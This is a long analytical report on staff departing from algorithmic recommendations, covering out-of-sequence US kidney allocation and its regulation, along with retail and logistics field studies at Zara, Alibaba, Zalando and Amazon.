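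Staff also began departing from the algorithm's order much earlier in the list. In the split pairs, the median position of the first bypass code fell from 393 in 2020 to 28 in 2024. This overstates the change in one respect, because positions count patients and a hospital can have many patients on the list. The median number of hospitals that had received an offer before the first bypass fell only from 14 to 10. Most of the drop in position came between 2020 and 2021, when the OPTN replaced local allocation areas with circles of 250 nautical miles, which may have brought more hospitals' patients near the top of each list. Still, a common definition of a hard-to-place kidney requires that doctors have declined it for 100 patients, and in 2024 staff usually departed from the order well before that point.

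The paired design can't rule out every difference in quality between a donor's two kidneys. One may have a cyst, an injury or awkward blood vessels, which the national data don't record. Right kidneys, whose shorter vein can make surgery harder, made up 58 percent of the out-of-sequence kidneys in split pairs. A hospital that takes one risky kidney may also not want a second from the same donor. These are plausible reasons for bypassing the sequence in individual cases, but donors' anatomy didn't change enough in four years to explain a 17-fold rise.

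### Who received the kidneys

There were 4,313 split pairs over the five years. The table compares the patients who received each kidney.

| | In sequence | Out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Median age | 57 | 60 |
| Men | 56.9% | 66.1% |
| Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| White | 50.9% | 55.4% |
| Asian | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| College degree | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| Private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Transplant before any dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
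| Median time on dialysis, for the others | 4.7 years | 2.7 years |
| Median distance the kidney travelled | 122 nautical miles | 164 nautical miles |
| Median cold time | 19.4 hours | 24.1 hours |

When a hospital receives an open offer, it can choose a patient who is easy to reach and likely to do well, and such patients tend to be wealthier. Hospitals make many such choices without having to justify them, and together these choices favour men with private insurance, though nobody set out to write a rule that does so.

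Cold time, in the last row, is how long a kidney is kept cooled without a blood supply. The kidney accepted second will usually have waited longer anyway, so the longer cold time doesn't show that bypassing caused delay. A better test of efficiency is where staff sent the second kidney. The hospital that had just accepted the first was an obvious candidate, yet only 14 percent of the out-of-sequence kidneys went there. The rest travelled a median of 171 nautical miles, compared with 99 for those that went to the same hospital. Yu and colleagues see this as evidence against the claim that bypassing is efficient. But median cold time was nearly the same for both groups, 24.1 and 23.7 hours, so the extra distance added little time.

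Patients who received kidneys out of sequence fared about as well as those who received them in sequence. After adjustment for age, insurance and several other characteristics, the hazard ratio for death was 0.84 (95 percent confidence interval 0.70 to 1.02). The estimated death rate was therefore 16 percent lower in the out-of-sequence group, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The hazard ratio for failure of the transplanted kidney was 0.87 (0.70 to 1.08). The listed adjustments don't include time on dialysis, which was shorter in the out-of-sequence group and could have improved its results. More importantly, both groups got a kidney, so the comparison can't show what happened to the patients whom staff skipped. The Times found that over five years, more than 1,200 people died after staff skipped them near the top of a waiting list for a kidney or another organ, though their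 doctors might have declined the organ.

Disparities also vary between hospitals. Parajuli, Leverson and colleagues (2026), in *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation*, studied 498 transplants at the University of Wisconsin, 89 of them out of sequence. Those 89 recipients were older and had waited a mean of 996 days, against 1,399 for the others, but the two groups didn't differ significantly by race or sex. Survival after four years was similar. The hospital had no standard record of why each kidney was allocated out of sequence.

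### The case for bypassing

The Association of Organ Procurement Organizations (AOPO) calls out-of-sequence allocation a "rescue pathway" that gets organs to patients who would otherwise not get them. In August 2025, members of the OPTN Kidney Committee reviewed figures on non-use, the share of recovered kidneys that are never transplanted. It had risen from under 20 percent in 2019 to about 28 percent. The mean time between the first and last electronic offer had reached almost 20 hours. Asking every hospital in turn takes time, so each refusal leaves the next hospital with an older kidney to consider.

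One committee member said that his programme gets 70 to 80 percent of its kidney transplants from open offers. He said a coordinator notified electronically may turn down a kidney that a surgeon would accept after a phone call. The surgeon has information that others lack about which risks are worth taking, and a call is a faster way to get it than going through the list. *Fixing a Mismatch* (Giorgakis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) similarly defends proper out-of-sequence allocation as a way to save organs while the algorithm offers them to hospitals that will refuse them.

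Performance targets add to the pressure. In 2020 regulators moved to grade procurement organisations on their results and to replace the lowest performers from 2026. Hospitals are judged on survival after one year. The American Society of Nephrology notes that most transplant programmes exceed 90 percent, so even a small decline can affect their standing, and some become cautious about which organs they accept. Procurement organisations must therefore place more kidneys with hospitals that have reason to refuse them, and neither target rewards anyone for keeping to the order. In an interview about the paired study (Yu 2026, in *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*), the surgeon Joel Adler said that under such pressures "workarounds are almost inevitable". A Florida judge has since allowed a new federal rule for removing weak procurement organisations to go ahead.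 The headline of Law360's *Organ Procurement Rule Could Spur 'Perverse Incentives'* suggests that the rule may make matters worse.

OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)*, a public explainer, points out that non-use of kidneys rose as bypassing rose. That doesn't show that bypassing fails to rescue kidneys, because procurement organisations were also recovering more kidneys from older and sicker donors. Hospitals refuse these kidneys more often, so non-use might have risen even faster without open offers. The selective logging that employees described biases the evidence the other way, because leaving out failed open offers makes the practice look more successful than it is.

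The quality of the kidneys is better evidence. The Times found that 37 percent of the kidneys that left the normal process in 2024 had above-average scores. Many of these would probably have been accepted through the list, as the other kidney in each of the split pairs was. The rescue argument is strong for a damaged kidney that has been cold for a day, but much weaker for the one Marcus lost.

### HRSA's directives and the dispute over definitions

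HRSA's directive of 21 February 2025 ordered the OPTN to make procurement organisations follow the list again. It required an audit of the "other" code, clearer codes overall, a ban on offers to hospitals in batches, and a definition of what counts as an offer. The OPTN had updated its refusal codes only twice in 25 years. HRSA also objected to offers by personal phone and text message, which neither it nor the OPTN could audit.

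The legal dispute is about a clause in federal rules that lets "a transplant program" give an organ to any medically suitable patient if the organ would otherwise go unused. HRSA reads this as a narrow power for hospitals. If a kidney has arrived and the intended patient turns out to be too ill for surgery, the hospital may use it for someone else. On this reading, a procurement organisation can't use the clause to skip patients, and even a hospital needs more than a general wish to avoid waste.

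The OPTN was slower to treat bypassing as a breach. In its March 2025 plan, members of its safety committee described the practice as an attempt to reduce waste in a system that couldn't cope with increasingly complex donors. The plan allowed 14 to 19 months just to revise the codes and train staff. HRSA replied on 30 May 2025, calling for more urgency. It ordered a public dashboard and told the network's review committee to look at each organisation's overall pattern. According to the Times, that committee had been closing more than 99.5 percent of individual cases without action.

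HRSA had asked for a definition that analysts could apply to data. In its letter of 13 May 2025, it warned that the share of organs that staff skipped with an "other" code had grown substantially since 2021, so a count that ignored this code would miss many cases. The OPTN had previously counted an organ only if staff offered it out of order and a patient accepted and received it. In June it changed "and" to "or" so that failed attempts would count too. It identified cases by the five codes in the table above, but said that some of them are consistent with policy. In its response of 6 June 2025, HRSA accepted the codes but rejected the exception, because procurement organisations enter these codes and the waste clause doesn't allow them to bypass the algorithm's order.

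The agreed measure can still count too many violations or too few. Staff sometimes enter code 799 when they rerun a match to skip patients whose doctors have already refused the kidney, which isn't a violation. In a ranked open offer, hospitals must enter ordinary refusal codes for the patients above the one they choose, so the count can miss a real bypass. HRSA expected practice to shift in response to its campaign and asked the network to watch for violations that the codes would miss. A falling rate on the dashboard could mean that staff follow the list more often or that they record departures under different codes.

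The dashboard opened in August 2025. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* reports that it showed 15.2 percent of all organ allocations out of sequence in June, compared with 19 percent of transplants from deceased donors in 2024. HRSA's *Sample allocation compliance report*, a template for individual procurement organisations, covers the rate, the quality of the kidneys, how many hospitals had an offer before the first bypass, and which hospitals received the organs. These details help to distinguish rescue from favouritism, for example by showing whether an organisation skips patients only for poor kidneys after 20 refusals or sends good kidneys to the same hospital every week.

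### Fewer bypasses and fewer donors

The first year of pressure from HRSA is a rough test of the rescue argument, because if bypassing saves kidneys, more should go unused during a crackdown. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile Index Rescoring* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) compares the years ending in October 2024 and October 2025. The non-use rates below are calculated from its counts of kidneys from adult donors, and the out-of-sequence rates use a slightly larger count of transplants.

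| | Year to October 2024 | Year to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kidneys recovered | 29,937 | 28,746 |
| Kidneys transplanted | 20,854 | 20,699 |
| Non-use | 30.3% | 28.0% |
| Transplants out of sequence | 20.2% | 16.8% |

Bypassing and waste both fell. The number of transplants also fell, by 155, mostly because there were fewer deceased donors rather than because of stricter adherence to the list. Axios reports that the number of deceased kidney donors dropped from 15,937 in 2024 to 15,274 in 2025. Thousands of people had removed themselves from donor registries amid scrutiny of the transplant system, including reports that teams had begun to remove organs from people who still showed signs of life.

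If hospitals had used the same share of kidneys as the year before, the smaller supply would have reduced transplants by 830, to about 20,024. Surgeons actually performed 20,699, so hospitals made up for about 675 of the 830 by using a larger share of the available kidneys.

This doesn't prove that following the list reduces waste. In October 2024 the OPTN also removed the donor's race and hepatitis C status from the KDPI, which changed the scores of many kidneys and may have affected hospitals' willingness to accept them. Procurement organisations may also have stopped recovering some kidneys that nobody was likely to want, which would lower non-use on its own. An HRSA official told the Kidney Committee that one organisation that had bypassed heavily saw its non-use fall after it returned to the list in early 2025, but a single case can't settle the matter. The figures do make it harder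 to argue that bypassing on the scale of 2024 was necessary.

The pattern by kidney quality fits this reading. Among the best kidneys, with KDPI scores up to 20 percent, the out-of-sequence share fell from 8.0 to 5.6 percent. Hospitals used about 97 percent of these kidneys in both years, so few were at risk of going unused. Among the worst, with scores above 85 percent, the share stayed at around 30 percent. Staff seem to have stopped making the bypasses that were hardest to defend, although the new scoring also moved some kidneys from one group to another. At an OPTN board meeting in April 2026, the head of the group working on the problem again reported less bypassing since 2025, but the published summary gives no rate.

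### A rescue pathway with a clock

If some kidneys do need faster placement, the OPTN could write the shortcut into the rules. Its Kidney Committee drafted a national policy in 2025, which the committee's June 2025 summary describes as a way to reduce non-use and make expedited offers more transparent. Under the triggers in the May 2025 draft, staff would first offer the kidney to certain priority groups and confirm each refusal. They could then start expedited placement if the kidney had been cold for six hours, or if the donor met at least two of these conditions:

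- more than five years of high blood pressure
- more than five years of diabetes
- age 60 or over
- death after the heart stopped, as opposed to brain death
- scarring of more than 10 percent of the filtering units in both kidneys

Kidneys from donors who met two conditions in 2023 had a non-use rate of 63.9 percent, against 27.9 percent overall. The six-hour rule was meant to catch problems that the list of conditions leaves out, such as damaged anatomy. Reviewers on the OPTN's data committee thought the criteria too broad, and the Kidney Committee's figures partly support them. About 33 percent of all transplants in 2024 would have qualified, but only 48 percent of the out-of-sequence ones. Yu and colleagues found that 22.6 percent of transplants were out of sequence. At that rate, of every 33 transplants that would have qualified, staff placed about 11 out of sequence and 22 through the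 ordinary list. The policy would therefore have permitted about half of the existing bypasses, while also allowing staff to bypass the list for twice as many kidneys that they had placed without doing so.

The record of cold time also has to be trustworthy. HRSA passed on the data committee's objection that nobody can reliably establish how long a kidney had been cold when staff first offered it out of sequence. The Kidney Committee replied that the software calculates cold time from when surgeons clamp the donor's blood vessels, and time-stamps every electronic offer. The log can show when the software sent a notification, but a phone call leaves no time stamp, and staff can enter the bypass up to 30 days later. An auditor may see that a kidney had been cold for seven hours at its last electronic offer, but be unable to tell that someone had promised it to a favoured hospital after three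 hours.

Some committee members therefore wanted every expedited offer to go through the software. Others feared that this would slow placement, because some busy hospitals don't study an offer until someone calls. A call could still follow the electronic offer, which would keep the surgeon's judgment in the process and establish when the offer was made. However, if staff gain more freedom after six hours, those who want to choose the hospital themselves have less reason to work quickly through the first patients.

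In January 2026, the OPTN board discussed another idea, which would save time while keeping the algorithm's order. Once a kidney entered the expedited pathway, several hospitals would consider it at once, and it would go to the highest-ranked patient whose hospital accepted. If ten hospitals each need an hour and only the eighth and tenth would accept, asking them one by one takes eight hours, while asking them all at once takes one. Either way, the kidney goes to the patient at the eighth hospital. But when all ten are asked at once, nine evaluate a kidney they don't receive, so software filters would first remove patients whose hospitals were unlikely to accept.

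Giorgakis and colleagues propose changing the ranking itself so that kidneys from older donors go first to older patients nearby. Placing a kidney with one of these patients would then no longer break the sequence. They cite a European programme that has matched donors and recipients aged 65 and over since 1999 and doubled the availability of kidneys from elderly donors within five years. The change would address one predictable reason for leaving the list, but others would remain, such as a surgeon finding an unexpected injury to a kidney. By April 2026 the OPTN's working group had criteria for an expedited kidney pathway and a definition of an offer that requires an electronic record. Several other parts of the reform were still in development or on hold.

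### Planning a new formula when staff leave the old one

The OPTN had meanwhile been designing a replacement for the match run's ranking, called continuous distribution. The present system sorts patients into classes with hard boundaries, so a small difference in distance can move someone behind a whole group. The new one would give each patient a score,

S = Σₖ wₖ · sₖ,

where sₖ is the patient's rating on attribute k, such as waiting time or tissue match, and wₖ is the weight of that attribute. Temple (2025), in *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025*, lists ten attributes. The draft rating for distance gives full points within 50 nautical miles of the donor's hospital, 85 percent of them at 250 miles and 25 percent at 500, with a gradual decline in between.

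Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology searched for weights that would balance the committee's goals, and the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients simulated the results. The project's main aim had been to introduce the score with as little disruption as possible until September 2023, when the OPTN's board told the committee to add three aims: reducing non-use, reducing out-of-sequence allocation, and considering an expedited pathway. Liyanage, Akizhanov and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary prevalence and practice patterns of out-of-sequence kidney allocation*, write that concern over the rise in bypassing halted development of the new policy.

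A hypothetical example shows why the planners had to consider compliance while designing the formula. Suppose that 50 percent of kidneys allocated in sequence go to patients who have waited more than five years, and that new weights would raise this to 60 percent. Of the kidneys allocated out of sequence, 30 percent go to these patients under either formula. If staff bypass the list for one kidney in five, long-waiting patients get 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 30 = 46 percent of all kidneys under the old formula and 54 percent under the new one, a gain of eight points instead of ten.

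But the bypass rate may depend on the formula. If the new ranking puts more patients whose doctors will refuse the kidney near the top, staff may lose patience and bypass the list sooner. At a bypass rate of 40 percent, the long-waiting patients' share is 48 percent, barely above its starting level. At 50 percent, the share falls to 45 percent, below its starting level, so a formula meant to be fairer makes the result less fair. Planners have reason to worry about this because bypassing rose steeply after the 2021 change to circles, though new performance grades were also putting pressure on procurement organisations in those years.

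A useful simulation must therefore predict both the ranking and what doctors and procurement staff will do with it. The registry tested nine combinations of models for whether hospitals would accept a kidney and whether anyone would use it. The best combination accounted for differences between hospitals and the number of earlier offers. It reproduced past trends in non-use but slightly underestimated the total. None of the nine could reliably simulate cold time, the hours a kidney spends on ice. Several procurement organisations use cold time to decide when to abandon the list, so the planners had no dependable way to predict how often staff would abandon a new one.

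## Algorithmic prices, orders and packing in shops and warehouses

Field studies in retail provide some of the best evidence on how much deviating from software helps or hurts. Retailers make thousands of similar decisions a week, measure the results in money or minutes, and can randomly assign which decisions follow the software. A transplant network can't easily calculate what a patient loses by being skipped.

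When staff depart from a company's automated recommendations, the company can correct the deviations by getting people to comply. It can also accommodate them by keeping its goals but choosing recommendations that allow for what people are likely to do. Or it can learn from them by changing what the system treats as a good decision. The choice matters because learning from deviations builds any bad habits into the software, and making people comply loses any good judgment behind the deviations.

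### Clearance prices at Zara

At the end of each season, the Spanish fashion chain Zara sells off its remaining clothes over ten to twelve weeks. Each week, one manager for each country decides which prices to cut and by how much. In the winter 2010 sales, these decisions covered more than 200 categories of women's clothing, each a set of similar products at the same price. Prices can't rise during the sales, and once two categories reach the same price, they must continue to share a price.

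*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) describes software that Zara built to help managers set prices during its sales. The software forecasts demand, searches for the prices that will bring in the most revenue over the rest of the sales, and recommends a price for each category. A manager who prefers another price can enter it and see a new revenue forecast. Where Zara owned the stores, managers had to use the software but could override it, while franchise managers could ignore it.

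Caro and Gallien (2011) report that Zara's clearance pricing software raised clearance revenue by about 6 percent in a controlled experiment covering all of the company's Belgian and Irish stores in 2008. Managers' bonuses depended on revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations without being forced. But in winter 2010, managers accepted only 61 percent of the recommended prices in countries where Zara owned the stores, and 46.4 percent in franchise countries. When managers deviated, they usually set a lower price than the software recommended. In franchise countries, they went lower in 38.5 percent of cases and higher in 15.1 percent. The median recommended markdown was zero, while the median markdown that managers chose was almost 20 percent.

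The managers were still using a rule from before the software arrived. Their weekly reports had shown the "rotation", the remaining stock divided by current weekly sales, and they cut the price if the stock would outlast the sales period. They usually aimed to sell at least 90 percent of the stock. The new software's screen copied the layout of the old reports, so the stock figures stayed prominent.

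The old rule can lose money. Suppose a shop has 100 coats left and six weeks to sell them. At €50 it sells ten a week, so the stock would last ten weeks and the rule calls for a price cut. At €30 it would sell 16 a week, but its revenue over the six weeks would be €2,880 instead of €3,000.

| | Coats sold in six weeks | Coats left | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the price at €50 | 60 | 40 | €3,000 |
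| Cut the price to €30 | 96 | 4 | €2,880 |

The cut sells all the coats but brings in €120 less, even if the unsold coats are worth nothing. A manager can see 40 unsold coats but not the revenue lost to a price cut.

The data fit this explanation, though it accounts for only part of the behaviour. For each extra week that a category's stock would last, the probability of a deviation was about 0.9 percentage points higher where Zara owned the stores and 1.0 points higher in franchises. Even ten extra weeks would add only about nine points to the average deviation rate of 39 percent in countries where Zara owned the stores.

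Workload had opposite effects on the two groups. With each additional price category in a product group, managers in own-store countries became 2.6 points more likely to deviate, and tended to merge categories so they had fewer prices to set. Franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely to deviate, although the evidence is weaker. They may have left the harder problems to the software. If so, they sometimes complied because they were short of time, not necessarily because they agreed with the prices.

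### Two changes to the screen

Zara tried to raise adherence by changing what managers saw. The company judges its sales by a measure called Y, the clearance revenue as a percentage of the initial stock's value at regular prices. If the regular price of the coats in the example was €80, keeping the clearance price gives a Y of 37.5 and cutting it gives 36.

In summer 2011 the software began to display Y, which had no significant effect on franchise managers' adherence. A manager who sees a Y of "36" on its own can't tell whether it is good. In summer 2012 Zara added the manager's own Y for the same product group and week of the previous year. Franchise adherence then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to adherence in own-store countries.

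Zara made each change everywhere at once, so this comparison isn't a randomised experiment. Managers in own-store countries had helped to design the changes, and according to UCLA Anderson Review they were already taking Y into account before it appeared on the screen. They are therefore an imperfect control group, and the comparison may understate the effect. Adherence rose by 15.3 points among the franchise managers who had complied least and fell by 4.7 points among those who had complied most. Some of that convergence would probably have happened anyway, because unusually low or high figures in one period tend to move back towards the average in the next.

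Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca reject the idea that the second change merely reminded managers that the software existed, since the first change would have done so too. Their argument is reasonable, and the remedy was inexpensive, but average adherence was still below 70 percent afterwards.

The effect on revenue is harder to establish. Both adherence and Y were higher in winter 2013 than in winter 2010, but the published values of Y are disguised, and other things changed in those three years. IESE Business School's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023) says that managers who deviated more earned less revenue. But a manager whose clothes are selling badly may both cut prices more often and earn less. The 6 percent gain from the 2008 trial is better evidence, but it measures the move from a manual process to the new one, not how much money a manager lost by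 rejecting any particular price.

Zara had good reasons to keep people involved. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention pricing software that tracked competitors and listed a textbook at $23 million, and other software that priced thousands of products at a penny. A manager may also know about a trend or a local holiday that the forecast misses. Zara therefore tried to correct the deviations by making its goal easier to see, while still allowing managers to disagree.

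### When an override pays

A company must carry out some of the decisions people rejected to find out whether their overrides are worth keeping. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, did this at a retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's software made decisions such as which parts to remove from which stores, and its merchants could override them. For the same part, randomly selected stores followed the software, so the researchers could compare profits with and without the merchants' overrides.

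Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent on average, but merchants did better than the software on parts whose sales were still growing. They did worse on parts with mature or declining sales. This is probably because software learns from past sales, and a new part has few of them. A merchant may know, for example, that a popular car is about to reach the age when its water pump fails.

Suppose merchants make 1,000 overrides, of which 800 concern older parts and lose $10 each, while 200 concern new parts and gain $15 each. The overrides lose $5,000 in total. Banning all of them would avoid that loss, but banning only those for older parts would also keep the $3,000 gain on new parts. A target of 100 percent adherence would therefore leave the company $3,000 worse off than the selective ban, even though most overrides are mistakes.

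A summary of research at another large retailer, *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, reports a similar division. Managers could improve forecasts by overriding them selectively when there was little historical data or the environment was very uncertain, but could make them worse when other people in the company put pressure on them or their incentives conflicted with accuracy. A company can write a rule based on a product's age, which is easy to look up, but it is harder to write one for pressure from a sales director, which rarely appears in the data.

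The online fashion retailer Zalando tried predicting which interventions would turn out badly, instead of writing a rule by hand. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues describe two large field experiments there. In the first, which covered 32,000 products in 12 countries, an algorithm scored the price changes that staff proposed. The researchers blocked the proposals with poor scores for a randomly chosen group of products, which improved results on average.

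The Zalando experiment supports selective correction, in which the company overrules a person only when it has evidence that this kind of intervention usually fails. It doesn't show that staff generally set worse prices than the software, because the experiment left out the interventions that looked most promising in order to limit the business risk. The predictions also need regular checking, because once the company blocks every proposal of a certain kind, it can't see how they would have worked out. Letting a few through at random would keep the evidence up to date.

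Letting salespeople adjust prices can improve on a crude price list and still fall short of a good algorithm. Columbia Business School's *Dealing Data* describes a firm that set list prices centrally and let its sales force adjust them locally. An analysis estimated that profits could have been up to 27 percent higher if the firm had used the same information to calculate a separate price for each market. That estimate assumes that customers would have responded to the new prices as the model predicted.

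### Larger boxes at Alibaba

Packing is a simpler task than pricing, and packers have less time to think about each decision. At warehouses run by the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, an algorithm assigns items to boxes and sets the order for packing them, so as to leave as little empty space as possible. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers departed from its instructions for 5.8 percent of packages, typically by switching to a larger box, which takes time because they have to fetch the box and start again.

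Sun and colleagues attribute these departures to two causes. In an "information deviation", the packer knows something the algorithm doesn't and finds a better solution. For example, she may see that a jacket folds smaller than its listed dimensions. In a "complexity deviation", she is unable or unwilling to carry out the instruction exactly. For example, the items may fit into the small box only if she turns each one the right way, and she has other orders waiting.

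The researchers concentrated on switches to larger boxes and changed the algorithm as follows:

1. A machine-learning model uses past packing records to predict which packages a packer is likely to move to a larger box.
2. The algorithm marks those packages as targets and prescribes a larger box from the start.
3. All other packages keep their original instructions.

Some invented numbers show why the change should apply only to some packages. Suppose that packing the small box takes 60 seconds, and that a packer who gives up and switches needs another 30. Starting with the large box takes 62 seconds, and its extra cardboard costs as much as four seconds of work. If p is the probability that the packer will switch, the expected costs in seconds are

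small box: 60 + p × (30 + 4)

large box: 62 + 4 = 66.

The algorithm should recommend the large box when p is above about 18 percent. If packers switch an order 30 percent of the time, the expected loss is about 70 seconds with the small box and 66 with the large one. If they switch it 5 percent of the time, the expected loss with the small box is only about 62 seconds, so the algorithm should keep recommending it. This calculation uses the expected loss J(r) from the beginning of the report, with a separate estimate of the packer's behaviour for each package.

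The experiment ran for two weeks in August and September 2018 and involved 757 workers and 782,360 packages. Alibaba randomly assigned each order to the old algorithm or the new one. Among the targeted packages, the share that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5 percent to 23.8 percent. Another abstract of the same paper, by Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022), gives 30.1 and 24.5 percent. Average packing time for the targeted packages fell by 4.5 percent.

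The time saved matters more than the drop in deviations, because a system can always raise its adherence rate by recommending what people were going to do anyway. Alibaba assigned orders at random, so differences between fast and slow packers are unlikely to explain the result.

The gain applies only to targeted packages. If these were one in ten, and took about as long to pack as the others, packing time across the warehouse would fall by less than half a percent. Even so, Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, estimates that Alibaba could save more than $2.6 million a year, and notes that cardboard costs may rise but that the shorter delays should more than make up for it. With the old algorithm, packers didn't move about seven in ten of the targeted packages to a larger box, so the new one wastes cardboard by prescribing larger boxes for many orders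 that would have fitted into smaller ones.

Alibaba still wanted quick packing in small boxes, but it accommodated its packers by no longer assuming that they would all follow every instruction. Whether this is the best response depends on why packers switch boxes. Suppose the product database lists a toy bear as five centimetres shorter than it is. Telling packers to obey would be pointless, because the bear doesn't fit in the prescribed box. Prescribing a larger box would save time on orders that the model identifies. Correcting the bear's dimensions would fix every order that contains one, and might reveal the same error in other toys from that supplier.

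If the packers switch because the arrangement is fiddly, there is no error to find. Training might help some of them, but the time it takes could cost more than the boxes. A prediction model can accommodate both kinds of deviation without distinguishing them. That makes it quick to introduce, but it also means a company can keep sending out larger boxes for years without noticing that its measurements are wrong.

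### Orders that managers bring forward

Store managers who order stock can deviate from the software more than packers can, and some of their deviations have shown what it lacked. Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied a supermarket chain whose software recommended orders for each product. They analysed orders, shipments and sales for 19,417 product-store combinations across five shops. Managers consistently brought orders forward from the busiest days to quieter ones.

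Software that minimises the cost of holding stock avoids delivering goods before the shop needs them, but early delivery can spread out the work of unloading and shelving. Suppose the software orders 100 cases for Tuesday and 200 for Friday, and the staff can shelve 150 a day without overtime. Moving 50 cases from Friday to Tuesday means storing them for three extra days, but it removes the overtime and leaves the aisles clearer when most customers come in.

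The 2007 working paper on the same study, by van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, concludes that the managers were adding value because they considered the cost of handling goods in the store and the extra sales that come from keeping shelves full, both of which the software ignored. How far managers brought orders forward depended on practical features of each product, such as its shelf space, how uncertain its demand was, and how large a case was compared with average sales. This pattern supports the paper's conclusion, since it would be hard to explain if managers had simply been careless or had disliked the software.

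The researchers then used these patterns to write a rule that changes the software's orders as managers do. In tests, the rule spread the handling work more evenly than the managers had, with a similar average amount of stock. A rule can also apply a manager's reasoning to every order, which she can't do herself when she has thousands of products. The study measured workload and days of stock, not profit, and covered only five stores of one chain.

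Not every change in timing reflects such knowledge. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a talk on a field experiment with another ordering system, describes store managers who kept postponing orders the software recommended and rushed to order when it recommended none. The researchers attribute this to behavioural biases. To distinguish bias from knowledge, a company can check whether the changes follow a cost that the software leaves out, such as Friday's overtime, and then whether including that cost improves results.

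Copying people's decisions without this check is riskier. *Automating the B2B Salesperson*, by Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, uses a technique called judgmental bootstrapping. For each salesperson at a company that sells to other businesses, a regression estimates how past prices depended on what the salesperson could see, such as the material cost, the order size and the client's identity. The model then sets prices as that salesperson usually would, applying the same knowledge consistently, regardless of the person's mood or tiredness on a given day.

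But the model learns from the prices the salesperson chose, not from the profit those prices produced. Its consistency therefore removes the salesperson's random errors but keeps the systematic ones. Trained on the decisions of Zara's managers, the same technique would have learned to cut the price of any coat that was selling slowly.

### Routes that drivers prefer

Amazon's delivery drivers receive a planned order of stops but often follow another, because they know where they can park, which streets are blocked in the morning and which customers are at home after lunch. In 2021, Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Center for Transportation and Logistics launched a public competition to learn from these deviations, called the Last Mile Routing Research Challenge. They gave research teams data on 6,112 routes that drivers had completed in five American metropolitan areas,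 including the stops, the packages, the travel times between stops and a grade of high, medium or low for each route's quality. The teams had to predict the order in which experienced drivers would visit the stops on new routes.

A conventional route planner minimizes total travel time. In this contest, even a faster route scored badly if it differed from the one the driver had taken. A perfect match scored zero, the best possible score, and the score rose as the order of stops diverged. Amazon was in effect treating the driver's completed route as the correct answer and its own idea of a short route as incomplete.

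The winners, William Cook, Stephan Held and Keld Helsgaun, combined both ideas. Drivers tended to finish one small delivery zone before starting the next, and to visit the zones in a regular order. The team extracted such patterns from the past routes and turned them into constraints, with a penalty for breaking them. They then used established methods to search for a short route with few penalties. Their method didn't require an explanation of why drivers preferred to finish a zone, but the reason may be that a driver who has parked can deliver to several addresses on foot.

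Researchers have kept using the data since the contest. In *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (2023), Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues reversed the usual calculation. An ordinary planner starts with a weight for travel between each pair of zones and finds the order with the lowest total weight. Their method starts with the orders that drivers chose and looks for weights that would give those orders the lowest totals. If drivers regularly take a five-minute detour to avoid going directly from zone A to zone B, the method gives the direct trip a weight more than five minutes above its travel time. The method's score would have placed second in the contest.

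A planner can apply this to streets and days that aren't in the data, as long as drivers' reasons stay the same. But the competition data contain only the routes that drivers completed, not the ones Amazon had planned for them, so researchers can't tell which stops a driver moved. A good score also doesn't show that the predicted route saves time or makes the work easier. The quality grades help keep the planner from learning poor routes, but a habit that most drivers share will still look like expertise, whether it's good or bad. To find out whether the learned routes are better, researchers would have to assign them to drivers at random and measure delivery times, missed deliveries and injuries.

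### Enforcement in Amazon's warehouses

Amazon has more recently considered the opposite response in its warehouses. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese report on a Business Insider investigation from July, describes software that recommends how many people should work in each part of a warehouse and when to move them. According to planning documents, Amazon expected to use it at dozens of North American sites and thought it could save hundreds of millions of dollars a year. But some managers ignored the recommendations, asked engineers to switch off the automation, or found other ways around it. In one document, enforcement was the ultimate goal for 2026. Another, quoted in Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, described enforcement as "our highest-leverage mechanism".

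Amazon disputes the report's central premise. It says it is testing the tools at a small number of American warehouses, that managers still make the final decisions, and that the documents describe isolated observations from an early stage. The savings are theoretical estimates, and no one has published a comparison of warehouses or shifts with and without the software.

According to Shopifreaks, the managers complained that the software overreacted to brief lulls in the flow of packages by recommending staff cuts, and that it took people away from urgent work. The managers were claiming to know things that the software did not, and Amazon could test those claims by checking what happened after each lull. But Amazon's documents also describe managers who kept more staff than they needed and altered time records to hide the hours.

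Hidden hours are a particular problem for software that plans staffing. Suppose 24 people process 4,800 packages in a shift, but the manager records the hours of four of them elsewhere. The software calculates that 20 people handled 240 packages each, when the real figure is 200. The next time it forecasts 4,800 packages, it will recommend 20 people, and the manager will have to add four more and hide their hours again to get the work done.

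If managers reject every staff cut that Amazon's algorithm proposes, nobody finds out whether the remaining workers would have coped. This partly supports the argument in one of the documents that Amazon can't really measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcement. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* likewise suggests that constant overrides made the system harder to improve. But Amazon doesn't need to enforce every recommendation to measure accuracy. It could enforce a random selection of those that managers reject, with an exception for safety, and compare the results with the rest. Kesavan and Kushwaha's experiment used a similar comparison and found some overrides worth keeping.

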